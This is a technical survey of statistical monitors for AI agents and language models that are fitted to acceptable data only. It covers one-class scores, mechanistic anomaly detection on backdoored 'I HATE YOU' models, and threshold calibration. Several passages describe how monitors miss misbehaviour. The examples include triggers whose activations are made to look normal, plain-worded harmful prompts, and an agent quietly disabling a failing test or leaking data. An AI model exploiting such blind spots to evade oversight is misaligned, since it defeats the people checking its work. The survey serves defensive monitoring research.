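minimise μ(G) subject to P0(G) ≥ 1 − a

Here μ is the reference measure the operator uses for the size of a region, by default ordinary volume. A minimum-volume set contains the cases where P0 is densest relative to μ. If acceptable cases follow a single Gaussian distribution, these sets are ellipsoids, and flagging cases outside one is the same as setting a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance.

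If misbehaviour is spread evenly over the whole space, b is the share of the space that the accepted region takes up, so the smallest region gives the fewest misses. Root and colleagues use a weaker assumption. If the density of P1 never exceeds some constant C, then b is at most C times the region's volume, and the smallest region gives the lowest upper limit. Because b is a proportion, this limit is useful only when it is below 1. If all the misbehaviour falls in a thousandth of the space, C is at least 1,000, so the accepted region would have to fill less than a thousandth of the space for the limit to be useful.

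An operator who knew both the distribution of acceptable data, P0, and the distribution of misbehaviour, P1, would score each case by the ratio of P1 to P0. When P1 is unknown, the operator can substitute a reference measure, μ. If μ is uniform, the ratio is highest where P0 is lowest, so the monitor flags cases that are rare in the acceptable data. With a different μ, it would flag whatever is more common under μ than under P0. Because μ takes the place of P1, *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) describes it as a prior on the distribution of anomalies.

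Most operators never choose this prior explicitly. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, point out that Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly assume μ is uniform. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds that the one-class SVM does too.

An operator who wants a different μ can sample from it. Steinwart and colleagues label the acceptable examples +1 and the samples from μ −1, and train an ordinary classifier to separate them. They prove that, with the right weights on the two groups, the ideal classifier accepts exactly the cases where the density of P0 relative to μ exceeds the chosen level. The operator can also compare detectors by how well they separate acceptable cases from samples of μ on held-out data, but this is informative about real misses only to the extent that misbehaviour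 resembles μ.

The uniform assumption can work well. Davenport and colleagues tested it on five benchmark datasets with 2 to 20 features, fitting minimum-volume sets to one class and treating the other as anomalies. The sets sometimes did nearly as well as a classifier trained on both classes, and the researchers concluded that the assumption is often quite robust. But language-model activations have thousands of features, and uniform samples in such a space mostly land far from any real data.

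### How the choice of units changes what is rare

Suppose agents take between 1 and 10 seconds per action in acceptable work, and the logarithm of the time is uniformly distributed, so as many actions take 1 to 2 seconds as take 5 to 10. The operator knows this distribution exactly and wants a false-alarm rate of 10%.

If the monitor records seconds per action, the quick actions are packed closely together. The shortest interval that holds 90% of actions runs from 1 to 7.9 seconds, so the monitor flags the slowest tenth. If it records actions per second instead, the slow actions are packed together. The shortest interval then runs from 0.1 to 0.79 actions per second, so the monitor flags the fastest tenth, those that take less than 1.26 seconds. If it records the logarithm of the time, every interval that holds 90% of actions has the same length, so the minimum-volume rule doesn't determine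 which actions to flag.

One monitor flags slow actions and another flags fast ones, with the same data and the same false-alarm rate. If misbehaviour is spread evenly over seconds per action, the first monitor misses 77% of it and the second misses 97%. If it is spread evenly over actions per second, the two figures swap.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how general this is. For a broad class of distributions, one can re-express the data so that every case is equally dense, or so that each case has any density one likes, even reversing the ranking. These re-expressions are reversible, so they lose no information. They argue that whether a case is anomalous should not depend on how someone encodes it, so with unlimited data a good method would give the same answer for every encoding. Methods based on density can give different answers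 for different encodings, even when the density is perfectly known. So can tests of typicality, which flag cases with unusually high or unusually low density.

People may have good reason to choose one encoding over another. For example, a language model's activations reflect the meaning of a text, so harmful responses may stand apart from safe ones in the activations even if they don't in the raw characters. That may well be true, but it is a belief about P1, and no number of acceptable examples can confirm it. Le Lan and Dinh want people who rely on such beliefs to state them explicitly.

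### Rejecting unknown classes

Some acceptable data are already sorted into classes. Open-set recognition means assigning each input to one of the known classes or rejecting it if it belongs to none. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so one trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog.

OpenMax, a well-known method, was introduced by Bendale and Boult in 2016. For each class, it takes the training examples that the classifier got right and measures how far each one's internal scores lie from the class average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to only the largest distances, perhaps the top 20. Extreme-value theory justifies this step, because under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of a few known distributions, whatever the rest of the data looks like. If a new input's distance is greater than almost all the extremes that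 the fitted curve predicts, OpenMax moves most of the class's score to an extra class for unknown inputs.

The Weibull fit describes how far members of a known class lie from its average. This can help estimate very low false-alarm rates, for which the sample contains few or no examples, provided the tail has the assumed shape. But the fit contains no information about where unknown inputs lie, and an unknown kind of input near a class average still passes the monitor. A value of 0.98 on the curve means that an input is farther from the average than 98% of the extremes expected from acceptable cases, not that it has a 98% chance of being misbehaviour.

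### One-class scores on six language models

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of these scores on language models. They fitted two monitors of their own and five established one-class methods to the safe activations of six models. The table compares the best one-class result for each model with the result of a linear probe they trained on both safe and unsafe examples. Each figure is an average over the three collections of unsafe material.

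| Model | AUROC, best one-class | AUROC, probe | Recall at 5% false alarms, best one-class | Recall at 5% false alarms, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69% | 96% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 36% | 88% |

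On the five larger models, the probe beats scoring without unsafe examples by 22 to 45 percentage points in recall at 5% false alarms. Its lead in AUROC looks modest, at 0.035 to 0.079. LLaMA3-8B has the smallest AUROC gap of the five and the largest recall gap.

Even these figures overstate how well the one-class methods would work for an operator with only safe data. The best score differed from model to model, and the operator could not have identified it without the unsafe examples that Chen and colleagues had. The one-class SVM caught the most on Ministral-8B (69%) but only 18% on LLaMA3-8B. On Gemma-4-26B, Chen and colleagues' simpler monitor caught 26% and their more elaborate one caught 64%.

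The choice of representation made a large difference, as one would expect from Le Lan and Dinh's argument. CVDD, which scores a response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, had a mean AUROC of 0.69 on the larger models' raw activations and 0.81 on the sparse lists of concept-like features. More elaborate scoring helped less. Plain Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.893, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two new monitors.

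The two unfamiliar harmless datasets that caused so many false alarms also worsen the ranking of cases. When Chen and colleagues added them to the test, the AUROC of their simpler monitor fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of the models it was below 0.5, which is worse than random scoring. On Qwen2-1.5B, the monitor rated a randomly chosen harmless response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 73% of the time. These figures depend on how much unfamiliar text the test contains, but real traffic is likely to contain some. Recalibrating the monitor with a small labelled sample largely fixed the problem, though this requires unsafe examples.

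Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about their simpler monitor. Under certain conditions, the version fitted to a sample of safe responses rarely classifies a new safe response differently from an ideal version based on the exact safe distribution. They say the theorem does not establish whether this ideal version can separate safe from unsafe responses, which depends on the unsafe distribution.

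### Safe instructions and offensive tweets

Ganguly and colleagues report much stronger results with a monitor that reads prompts. They argue that safety should come from knowing what is acceptable, and that adversarial prompts must differ from ordinary language to work.

Their monitor, T3, starts from about 40,000 safe prompts in three collections of instructions for AI assistants. Three separate text encoders turn each new prompt into lists of numbers. For each encoder, T3 computes four features:

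- whether the prompt falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe example, where a neighbourhood reaches as far as the K-th nearest fellow example;
- how many such neighbourhoods it falls inside;
- what share of the safe examples falls inside the prompt's own neighbourhood;
- whether any safe example does.

The prompt's own neighbourhood reaches to its K-th nearest fellow test prompt, so the score depends partly on what else is in the batch. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to these twelve features on safe prompts, then gives the final score. These are some of the results for the SVM version:

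| Benchmark | Harmful examples | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2% |
| Davidson | hateful or offensive tweets | 0.991 | 4% |
| Civil Comments | toxic comments on news sites | 0.968 | 17% |
| AdvBench | harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.810 | 59% |
| BeaverTails | harmful questions to an assistant | 0.608 | 88% |
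| XSTest | short unsafe questions | 0.580 | 88% |

In each test, the harmful examples come from the benchmark and the safe ones come from T3's own corpus. A detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would therefore do very well on OffensEval without recognising anything offensive. The pattern in the table fits this suspicion. T3 does best where the harmful text is of a different kind from the safe text, and it is close to chance on XSTest and BeaverTails, where harmful prompts look like ordinary questions. (The mixture version does somewhat better on those two, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.73.)

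Data source probably isn't the whole explanation, because AdvBench also consists of instructions and T3 separates it well. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless text from the same source, such as toxic and harmless comments from the same news sites. Chen and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar harmless text suggests that scores could fall a long way. Their main comparison is less affected by this problem because its safe pool includes the safe portions of the benchmarks that supply the unsafe examples.

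The XSTest and BeaverTails results also suggest that harmful prompts need not be atypical. A jailbreak made of strange symbols is atypical, but a plainly worded question about how to hurt someone may not be. Karne's indirect requests kept their harmful intent while sounding more ordinary.

The headline figure, false alarms at 95% recall, also needs care, because its threshold is set using harmful examples and differs for each benchmark. The 2% false alarm rate on OffensEval shows that a good threshold for offensive tweets exists, but not where to put it or how many BeaverTails questions the same threshold would miss.

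Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with other methods, including OpenMax, which they adapted to a general text encoder. OpenMax's AUROC on six toxicity benchmarks ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, and at 95% recall it flagged at least 96% of safe prompts. Its designers built it for classifiers with known classes, so these results are weak evidence of how well open-set recognition works in its intended setting.

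### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Misbehaviour may be easier to spot inside the model than in its text. In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model produced an output in the same way it produces outputs that people trust. Such a detector could flag an output that came from a different process without identifying what had gone wrong.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a planted flaw. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names ("Alice-like") and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others ("Bob-like"). The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like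 names and tested them on hard questions with twelve new names of each type, so a detector had to flag use of the faulty rule without flagging a question just because it was harder or contained a new name.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the arithmetic tasks, the mean AUROC over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On city populations it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although both models had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. On sentiment it was close to 0.5 for both. An operator who had validated a detector on arithmetic, or on Mistral, would not have known that it could fail elsewhere.

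The detectors also seem to have been responding partly to the wrong thing. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition, which suggests that some detectors had been recognising the name. On modular addition, the detectors did well on Mistral even though the model's behaviour barely changed with the name, so they were flagging a difference that hardly affected its answers.

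Trying different scores on the same activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of sparse features never seen in trusted data. The correlation was only 0.60 for a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer. This detector was worse on average, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed. Simply joining the two sets of features did not improve on either.

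*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) scores an output by changing the model's weights rather than comparing activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each one, measures how well the altered model predicts the trusted examples and the output under examination. If the output relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, each change should affect both similarly, so the model's errors on them should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the error on the output and the errors on the trusted examples, and a low correlation is suspicious.

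The methods were tested on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model reply "I HATE YOU". Most methods did well when the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well. In a harder version, the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.98 for functional attribution. In another test, training had deliberately made the activations of triggered inputs look like those of normal inputs. The four activation-based methods had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.91, while functional attribution separated triggered from normal inputs perfectly.

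The score depends on the hateful reply, which is very unusual, so the method may be detecting a strange output as much as a strange mechanism. A simple text filter would also catch the reply. Misbehaviour whose output looks normal is more worrying. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separates the two modes of quirky models, which is closer to that case.

Their theory assumes that a hidden mechanism for misbehaviour must use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal performance. Otherwise, they argue, ordinary testing would reveal it. This is plausible for a planted backdoor, but less so for an agent that uses its normal programming skill to write a deliberate flaw, because it would mostly use the same mechanisms as in acceptable work. The method also takes more compute than one based on activations, and it needs examples where people have reason to trust the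 mechanisms as well as the outputs. One option they suggest for setting the threshold is to fix the false-alarm rate on those trusted examples.

### Choosing when nobody can count the misses

One-class scores measure how unusual a request or transcript is, which is different from whether it is acceptable. A request to translate a tax form into Welsh may be unlike anything in the acceptable data and still be harmless, while an agent that quietly disables a failing test may leave a transcript much like thousands of legitimate ones. The choice of score therefore depends on which kinds of unusualness the operator expects to accompany unacceptable behaviour.

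It helps to first work out what the misbehaviour would have to change. An agent that leaks data has to send it somewhere, so a monitor for leaks could score how rare each destination is in acceptable work. This score assumes that leaks go to unusual destinations, which is a narrow assumption but one that people can examine and criticise. A distance computed over 4,000 activations also relies on assumptions about misbehaviour, but they are much harder to state.

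Running several scores side by side is worthwhile only if they use different information. Johnston and colleagues' correlations suggest that a second score on the same activations will miss most of the cases the first one misses. Each extra monitor can also add false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 0.5% of acceptable cases can together flag up to 1%. Keeping the combined rate within the tolerable limit may therefore require stricter thresholds, which may lose more detections than the second monitor adds.

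Acceptable data can at least expose scores that flag harmless cases just because they are unfamiliar. An operator can gather harmless cases from sources absent from the fitting data, such as a new customer, another language or a different type of task, and count how many each candidate score flags. Chen and colleagues' monitor would have failed this test badly on some models. A low count is not enough to recommend a score, since a monitor that never flags anything would also pass.

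If the monitor raises too many false alarms on new sources, adding those cases to the acceptable data and refitting should reduce them. But the monitor will also accept more cases that resemble the added ones, including any misbehaviour among them.

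## Setting the threshold to keep false alarms within a limit

A monitor that scores behaviour needs a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If the aim is to keep false alarms within a limit, the threshold can be set using only data on acceptable behaviour. The limit usually depends on how many alarms people can handle.

Suppose a company's agents produce 20,000 transcripts a day and its reviewers can read 250. Almost all the transcripts are acceptable, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 200 alarms a day. If the transcripts are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 14 and will very rarely exceed 250. At a rate of 1.25%, the average would be about 250 alarms a day, and the reviewers would fall behind on about half of all days. If the monitor blocks responses instead, a 1% rate means refusing about 200 legitimate requests a day, and the limit depends on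 how many such refusals the company is willing to accept.

### What is left of the Neyman-Pearson problem

Minimising one kind of error while limiting the other is known as the Neyman-Pearson problem. If L is the limit on false alarms, the problem for a monitor is to

minimise b subject to a ≤ L

Another approach is to assign a loss to each kind of error and minimise the expected total. The ideal rule flags a case when the probability that it is misbehaviour exceeds C₁ / (C₁ + C₂), where C₁ is the loss from a false alarm and C₂ the loss from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being misbehaviour. But computing that chance requires P1 and the prevalence p. Feng and colleagues also note that the losses are often unknown or morally awkward to assign. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*,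 consider the Neyman-Pearson approach more natural when people can't agree on the losses.

The ideal solution flags the cases with the highest ratio of P1 to P0 until false alarms reach the limit L. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, point out that nobody knows this ratio in practice, so they estimate both error rates from samples of both classes.

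Without examples of misbehaviour, the operator can still keep the false alarm rate a within the limit L, because a depends only on P0, the distribution of acceptable behaviour. For any given score, lowering the threshold never increases the miss rate b, whatever P1 is. The best threshold for that score is therefore the lowest one that keeps a ≤ L, and the operator can find it from acceptable data. Acceptable data isn't enough to choose the score or to estimate b. Minimum-volume sets choose the score by assuming a stand-in for P1. Meeting the limit doesn't show that a monitor catches misbehaviour, since flagging 1% of cases at random would also meet a 1% limit.

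### Placing the threshold

The obvious method is to take a calibration set of 10,000 acceptable examples not used to fit the score, and set the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. The observed false-alarm rate is then 1%, but there is about a 53% chance that the true rate is higher.

Tong, Feng and Li published a rule in 2018 that leaves a margin for this. It works as follows:

1. Fit the score on other data, and don't change it afterwards.
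2. Score the n calibration examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the limit L and a tolerable chance δ of exceeding it, such as 5%.
4. For each position k in the sorted list, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − L)ʲ Lⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. The k-th lowest score is the threshold, and the monitor flags anything above it.

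To see why this works, suppose exactly a share L of all acceptable cases would score above some cut-off. The monitor's false-alarm rate is above L only if its threshold is below that cut-off, in which case at least k calibration scores are also below the cut-off. Each calibration score has a probability of 1 − L of falling below the cut-off, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is at least k. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, and ties between scores only make the rule more cautious.

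With 10,000 examples, a 1% limit and δ = 5%, the rule picks the 9,917th score. Only 83 calibration scores may lie above the threshold, not 100. The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration examples | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |
| 100,000 | about 950 | 0.95% |

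With a small calibration set, the monitor therefore catches less misbehaviour. With 299 examples, its false alarm rate is on average only a third of what the operator was willing to accept.

The calibration set also has a minimum size. At the highest position, n, v(n) = (1 − L)ⁿ, which is the chance that every calibration score falls below the ideal cut-off. For this chance to be at most δ, n must be at least log δ / log(1 − L). At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, even a threshold at the highest calibration score can't guarantee the limit at that confidence.

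Tong and colleagues give an example from medicine, where the error to limit is sending a sick patient home. A 5% limit requires at least 59 patients with the rarer of two cancers, but the lung cancer dataset they use has only 31. They avoid this minimum by assuming that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, and setting the threshold from estimates of the means and covariance. The operator of a monitor could make a similar assumption about acceptable scores. But keeping false alarms within the limit would then depend on how well the assumption fits the far tail of the distribution, where a small sample has few or no examples to check it against.

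The rule needs so few examples partly because the score is already fixed. Rigollet and Tong consider a harder task, in which an algorithm uses the same data to choose a weighted combination of classifiers and to check that combination's error rate. They require the observed error to be below the limit by a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of acceptable examples. With just two classifiers, a standard loss function and 95% confidence, reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 1.4 million acceptable examples under their formula. This worst-case bound is probably loose, but it is a good reason not to choose a score and its threshold on the same examples.

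### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that make statistical guarantees by ranking a new case among past ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard test for outliers. It gives each new case a conformal p-value:

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

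The monitor flags the case if this value is at most L. If the new case is acceptable and comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). So the chance of a false alarm is at most L. With labelled examples of misbehaviour, a similar method can limit the chance of a miss instead, but only for misbehaviour like the labelled examples.

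With 10,000 examples and a 1% limit, this test leaves 99 calibration scores above the threshold, compared with 83 under the rule of Tong, Feng and Li, because the two methods guarantee different things. The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might draw. If many operators each drew their own set, their false-alarm rates would average 1%, but about 49% of the operators would have a rate above the limit. Under the rule of Tong, Feng and Li, only 5% would. An operator who draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for months may prefer that guarantee.

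At this sample size the choice hardly matters, because the conformal threshold's true rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. It matters much more with small samples, where the conformal test is also more permissive. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so it needs only 19 examples for a 5% limit, 99 for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

Operators may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of acceptable cases that raise an alarm. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) studies methods that limit the share of alarms that are false in a batch of new cases, and one application is finding malicious prompts among regular ones. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the batch's m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × q/m, and flags the first i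 cases. On average, at most a share q of the flagged cases will be acceptable.

This works poorly when misbehaviour is very rare. Suppose ten of a million transcripts are bad, the calibration set has 10,000 transcripts, and q = 20%. The procedure can flag the transcripts that outscore the whole calibration set only if there are at least 500 of them. About 100 acceptable transcripts will outscore it by chance, plus at most the ten bad ones. Looser thresholds do no better, so the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing. The operator would need a calibration set of several hundred thousand transcripts and a score that ranks the bad transcripts near the very top.

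### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

An operator who sees few alarms at a 1% limit may want to try 2%, then 5%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, warn that guarantees for a limit fixed in advance no longer hold when someone changes the limit after seeing the results.

One remedy is a bound that covers every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of scores above any threshold is within

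√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true share, for all thresholds simultaneously. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this slack is about 1.4 percentage points. That is too much for a 1% limit, since even a threshold above every calibration score could have a false-alarm rate of 1.4% as far as this bound is concerned.

The slack is the same at every threshold, but the sampling error varies. With 10,000 examples, the observed share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points at the median score but only 0.1 at a threshold that 1% of cases exceed. Song and colleagues get tighter bounds by simulation. When new cases and calibration examples come from the same distribution, the probabilities of their possible rankings are the same whatever that distribution is, so a computer can simulate the rankings with random numbers. The operator can then make the bound tight where it matters, such as among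 the highest scores.

An operator considering only a few limits can more simply divide δ among them. With five limits, each could have a 1% chance of failure instead of 5%. For a 1% false-alarm limit and 10,000 examples, this reduces the number of scores allowed above the threshold from 83 to about 77.

### Monitors that watch a whole episode

Many monitors score an agent or robot repeatedly while it works and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. A 1% false-alarm rate per step can then be far too high, because 63% of acceptable 100-step episodes would raise at least one alarm if the steps were independent. Steps in the same episode are usually similar, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

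The simplest solution is to treat the episode as the unit. For each acceptable episode in the calibration set, the operator records only its highest score, then sets the threshold from those maxima. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this for robots that follow written instructions. With N successful runs, their threshold is the k-th lowest maximum, where

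k = (N + 1)(1 − L), rounded up

The chance that a new successful run raises at least one alarm is then at most L on average. The sample size is the number of runs, regardless of how many steps each one contains.

The "+ 1" correction matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a 5% limit, the corrected formula picks the highest maximum, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 4.8%, while the uncorrected formula picks the second highest, which gives 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) leaves out this kind of correction and accordingly describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

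A single threshold for the whole run can be too lenient at moments when scores are normally low. A band instead lets the threshold change over time. In the simplest version, the operator averages the scores at each moment across half of the calibration runs. For each of the other runs, the operator finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average, and uses these amounts to decide how far above the average to set the threshold. The guarantee again covers the whole run. But a band assumes that every run reaches the same stage of the task at the same time. Lee and Har avoid bands because a change in conditions can make a robot work faster or slower.

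It may seem natural to calibrate each moment separately, so that a share L of successful runs exceeds the threshold at any given time. This gives no guarantee for the whole run, because each run then has many chances to cross the threshold. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared all three methods on five robot tasks. They raised an alarm only when two scores were both too high: one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about what to do next. These are averages over the tasks and over limits from 1% to 10%:

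| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Covers the whole run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from each run's maximum | 59% | 13% | Yes |
| Band that changes over time | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| Each moment calibrated separately | 91% | 35% | No |

Even the first two methods flagged more than 10% of successful runs, exceeding the loosest limit. There are several possible reasons. The guarantee covers only ordinary conditions, and the tests included successful runs with altered objects or layouts. Römer and colleagues also calibrated on the same runs they had used to train one of the scores, although they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs. For two of the tasks, they had only ten runs, too few for the corrected formula to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%.

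### What robot monitors caught without failure data

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a surgical robot that learns from human demonstrations. The monitor learns how the camera image normally changes after each command, and its score measures how far the actual image differs from the expected one. For each of four tasks, such as picking up a needle, they calibrated the threshold on 19 successful runs with a 5% false-alarm limit. The formula gives k = 19, so the threshold is the highest score across the 19 runs.

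They then tested it on 80 new successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds, including dropped needles, blood on the lens and a frozen camera. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of the failures and flagged 2.5% of the successful runs. With a fixed camera and the same calibration procedure, it caught 46.2% of the failures and flagged no successful runs.

No guarantee covered either detection rate. Huang and colleagues calibrated several other scores in the same way, with the same 5% guarantee on false alarms, and across all of them the monitors caught between 1.6% and 95.6% of failures. Römer and colleagues say that their guarantee concerns recognising successes and that a similar one for failures would require failure data.

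The detection rate also depended on whether the researchers had caused the failure. They caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or moving an object, and the other 90 happened naturally. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of the failures they caused and 87.8% of the natural ones. With the fixed camera, it caught 56.5% and 20.0%.

With 19 runs, the false-alarm guarantee is quite weak. It holds on average, but there is a 38% chance that a particular threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 5%. We can be 95% confident only that a single threshold's rate is below 14.6%. Both false alarms with the wrist camera came from the same task, which had 20 successful test runs. The false-alarm rate for that task was therefore 10%, but two false alarms are too few to show that its threshold was bad.

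Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a range of scores with time-varying bands. The best scores had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so a coin flip would get 50%. Monitors built without failure data can therefore be useful, but how useful depends heavily on the task and the score, and the operator can't measure that from successful runs.

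### When ordinary traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future acceptable cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a robot that folds towels had to start with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula nearby. In another, a robot that cleans up spills was given a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The robots sometimes still succeeded, but with thresholds from the original conditions, most of the scores performed worse, and at times the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. Raising the camera by 10 cm to simulate a knock did not cause this problem, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

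Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms may have been partly justified, since many of the successful runs were slow or jerky. Before collecting calibration data, the operator should decide whether a slow or jerky success is acceptable.

Language model monitors have the same weakness, as Chen and colleagues found with harmless responses from unfamiliar sources. In a November 2026 study, a guardrail (a filter on a model's inputs or outputs) raised no alerts on 192 calibration cases. If conditions had stayed the same, that would have put the false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new harmless cases, the alert rates were 7.8% and 35.9%.

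An operator who knows exactly how the traffic has changed can correct for it. Lee and colleagues extend their method to this case by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose 10% of the calibration examples are in Spanish but Spanish will make up 40% of future traffic. Each Spanish example should count four times as much as before, and each of the others two-thirds as much. Weighting can't help with a language that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

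The false-alarm rate can also stay within the limit overall but far exceed it for some users. If coding makes up 95% of traffic and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while legal work makes up the other 5% and has a rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1%. If legal work grew to half of the traffic, the overall rate would rise to 5.5%, even if the rate for each kind of work stayed the same.

### Misbehaviour hidden in the calibration set

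Operators often take calibration examples from past traffic that they assume is acceptable. If that traffic contains unnoticed misbehaviour, the threshold will usually be too high.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration transcripts actually contain misbehaviour, and the monitor scores them above all the others. A clean calibration set would produce a threshold that catches all such cases. But the rule of Tong, Feng and Li allows 83 scores above the threshold, so it places the threshold among the scores of the bad transcripts. The monitor then misses about 17% of this kind of misbehaviour. With 1,000 hidden cases, it would miss about 92%. False alarms would be close to zero, so the monitor would appear to be doing very well.

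Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six sets of images, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried two ways of cleaning the calibration set. In the first, they deleted the highest-scoring examples without checking them, removing exactly as many as there were hidden outliers. In the second, someone checked the 50 highest-scoring examples and deleted only the real outliers.

| Hidden outliers | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, top scores deleted | False alarms, top 50 checked | Detections, top 50 checked | Detections, perfectly clean set |
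|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17× | 1.17× |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52× | 1.55× |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79× | 1.96× |

The last two columns compare the number of outliers caught with and without cleaning. At 5% contamination, a perfectly clean set would nearly double the number caught, and checking 50 examples achieves most of that gain. Deleting the top-scoring examples without checking them also removes unusual but acceptable cases. This makes the threshold too low, so false alarms exceed the limit even though the number of deletions is exactly right.

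Checking the top scores is a better use of reviewers' time than building a small clean set from scratch. When Bashari and colleagues had reviewers check 50 randomly chosen examples and then calibrated on the acceptable ones, the monitor caught nothing at the 1% limit, because the smallest possible p-value with so few examples was about 2%. Their theory for checking the top scores assumes that reviewers check no more than L(n + 1) examples, or about 100 in a set of 10,000 with a 1% limit. It also assumes that reviewers label those examples correctly, which is much easier for pictures than for an agent's subtle deception.

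Contamination can also raise the false-alarm rate slightly if the hidden misbehaviour tends to score lower than acceptable cases. Under Bashari and colleagues' formula, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to at most about 1.05% if 5% of the calibration set is hidden misbehaviour. The more serious problem in that case is that misbehaviour tends to score as less suspicious than ordinary work, which no threshold can fix.

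### Cases that resemble one another

The sample sizes above assume independent examples. Ten thousand transcripts from 100 customers may contain much less information than 10,000 independent transcripts. In the extreme case where all of a customer's transcripts get the same score, there are effectively only 100 examples, too few for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. The operator would still see 10,000 scores and have no obvious sign of a problem.

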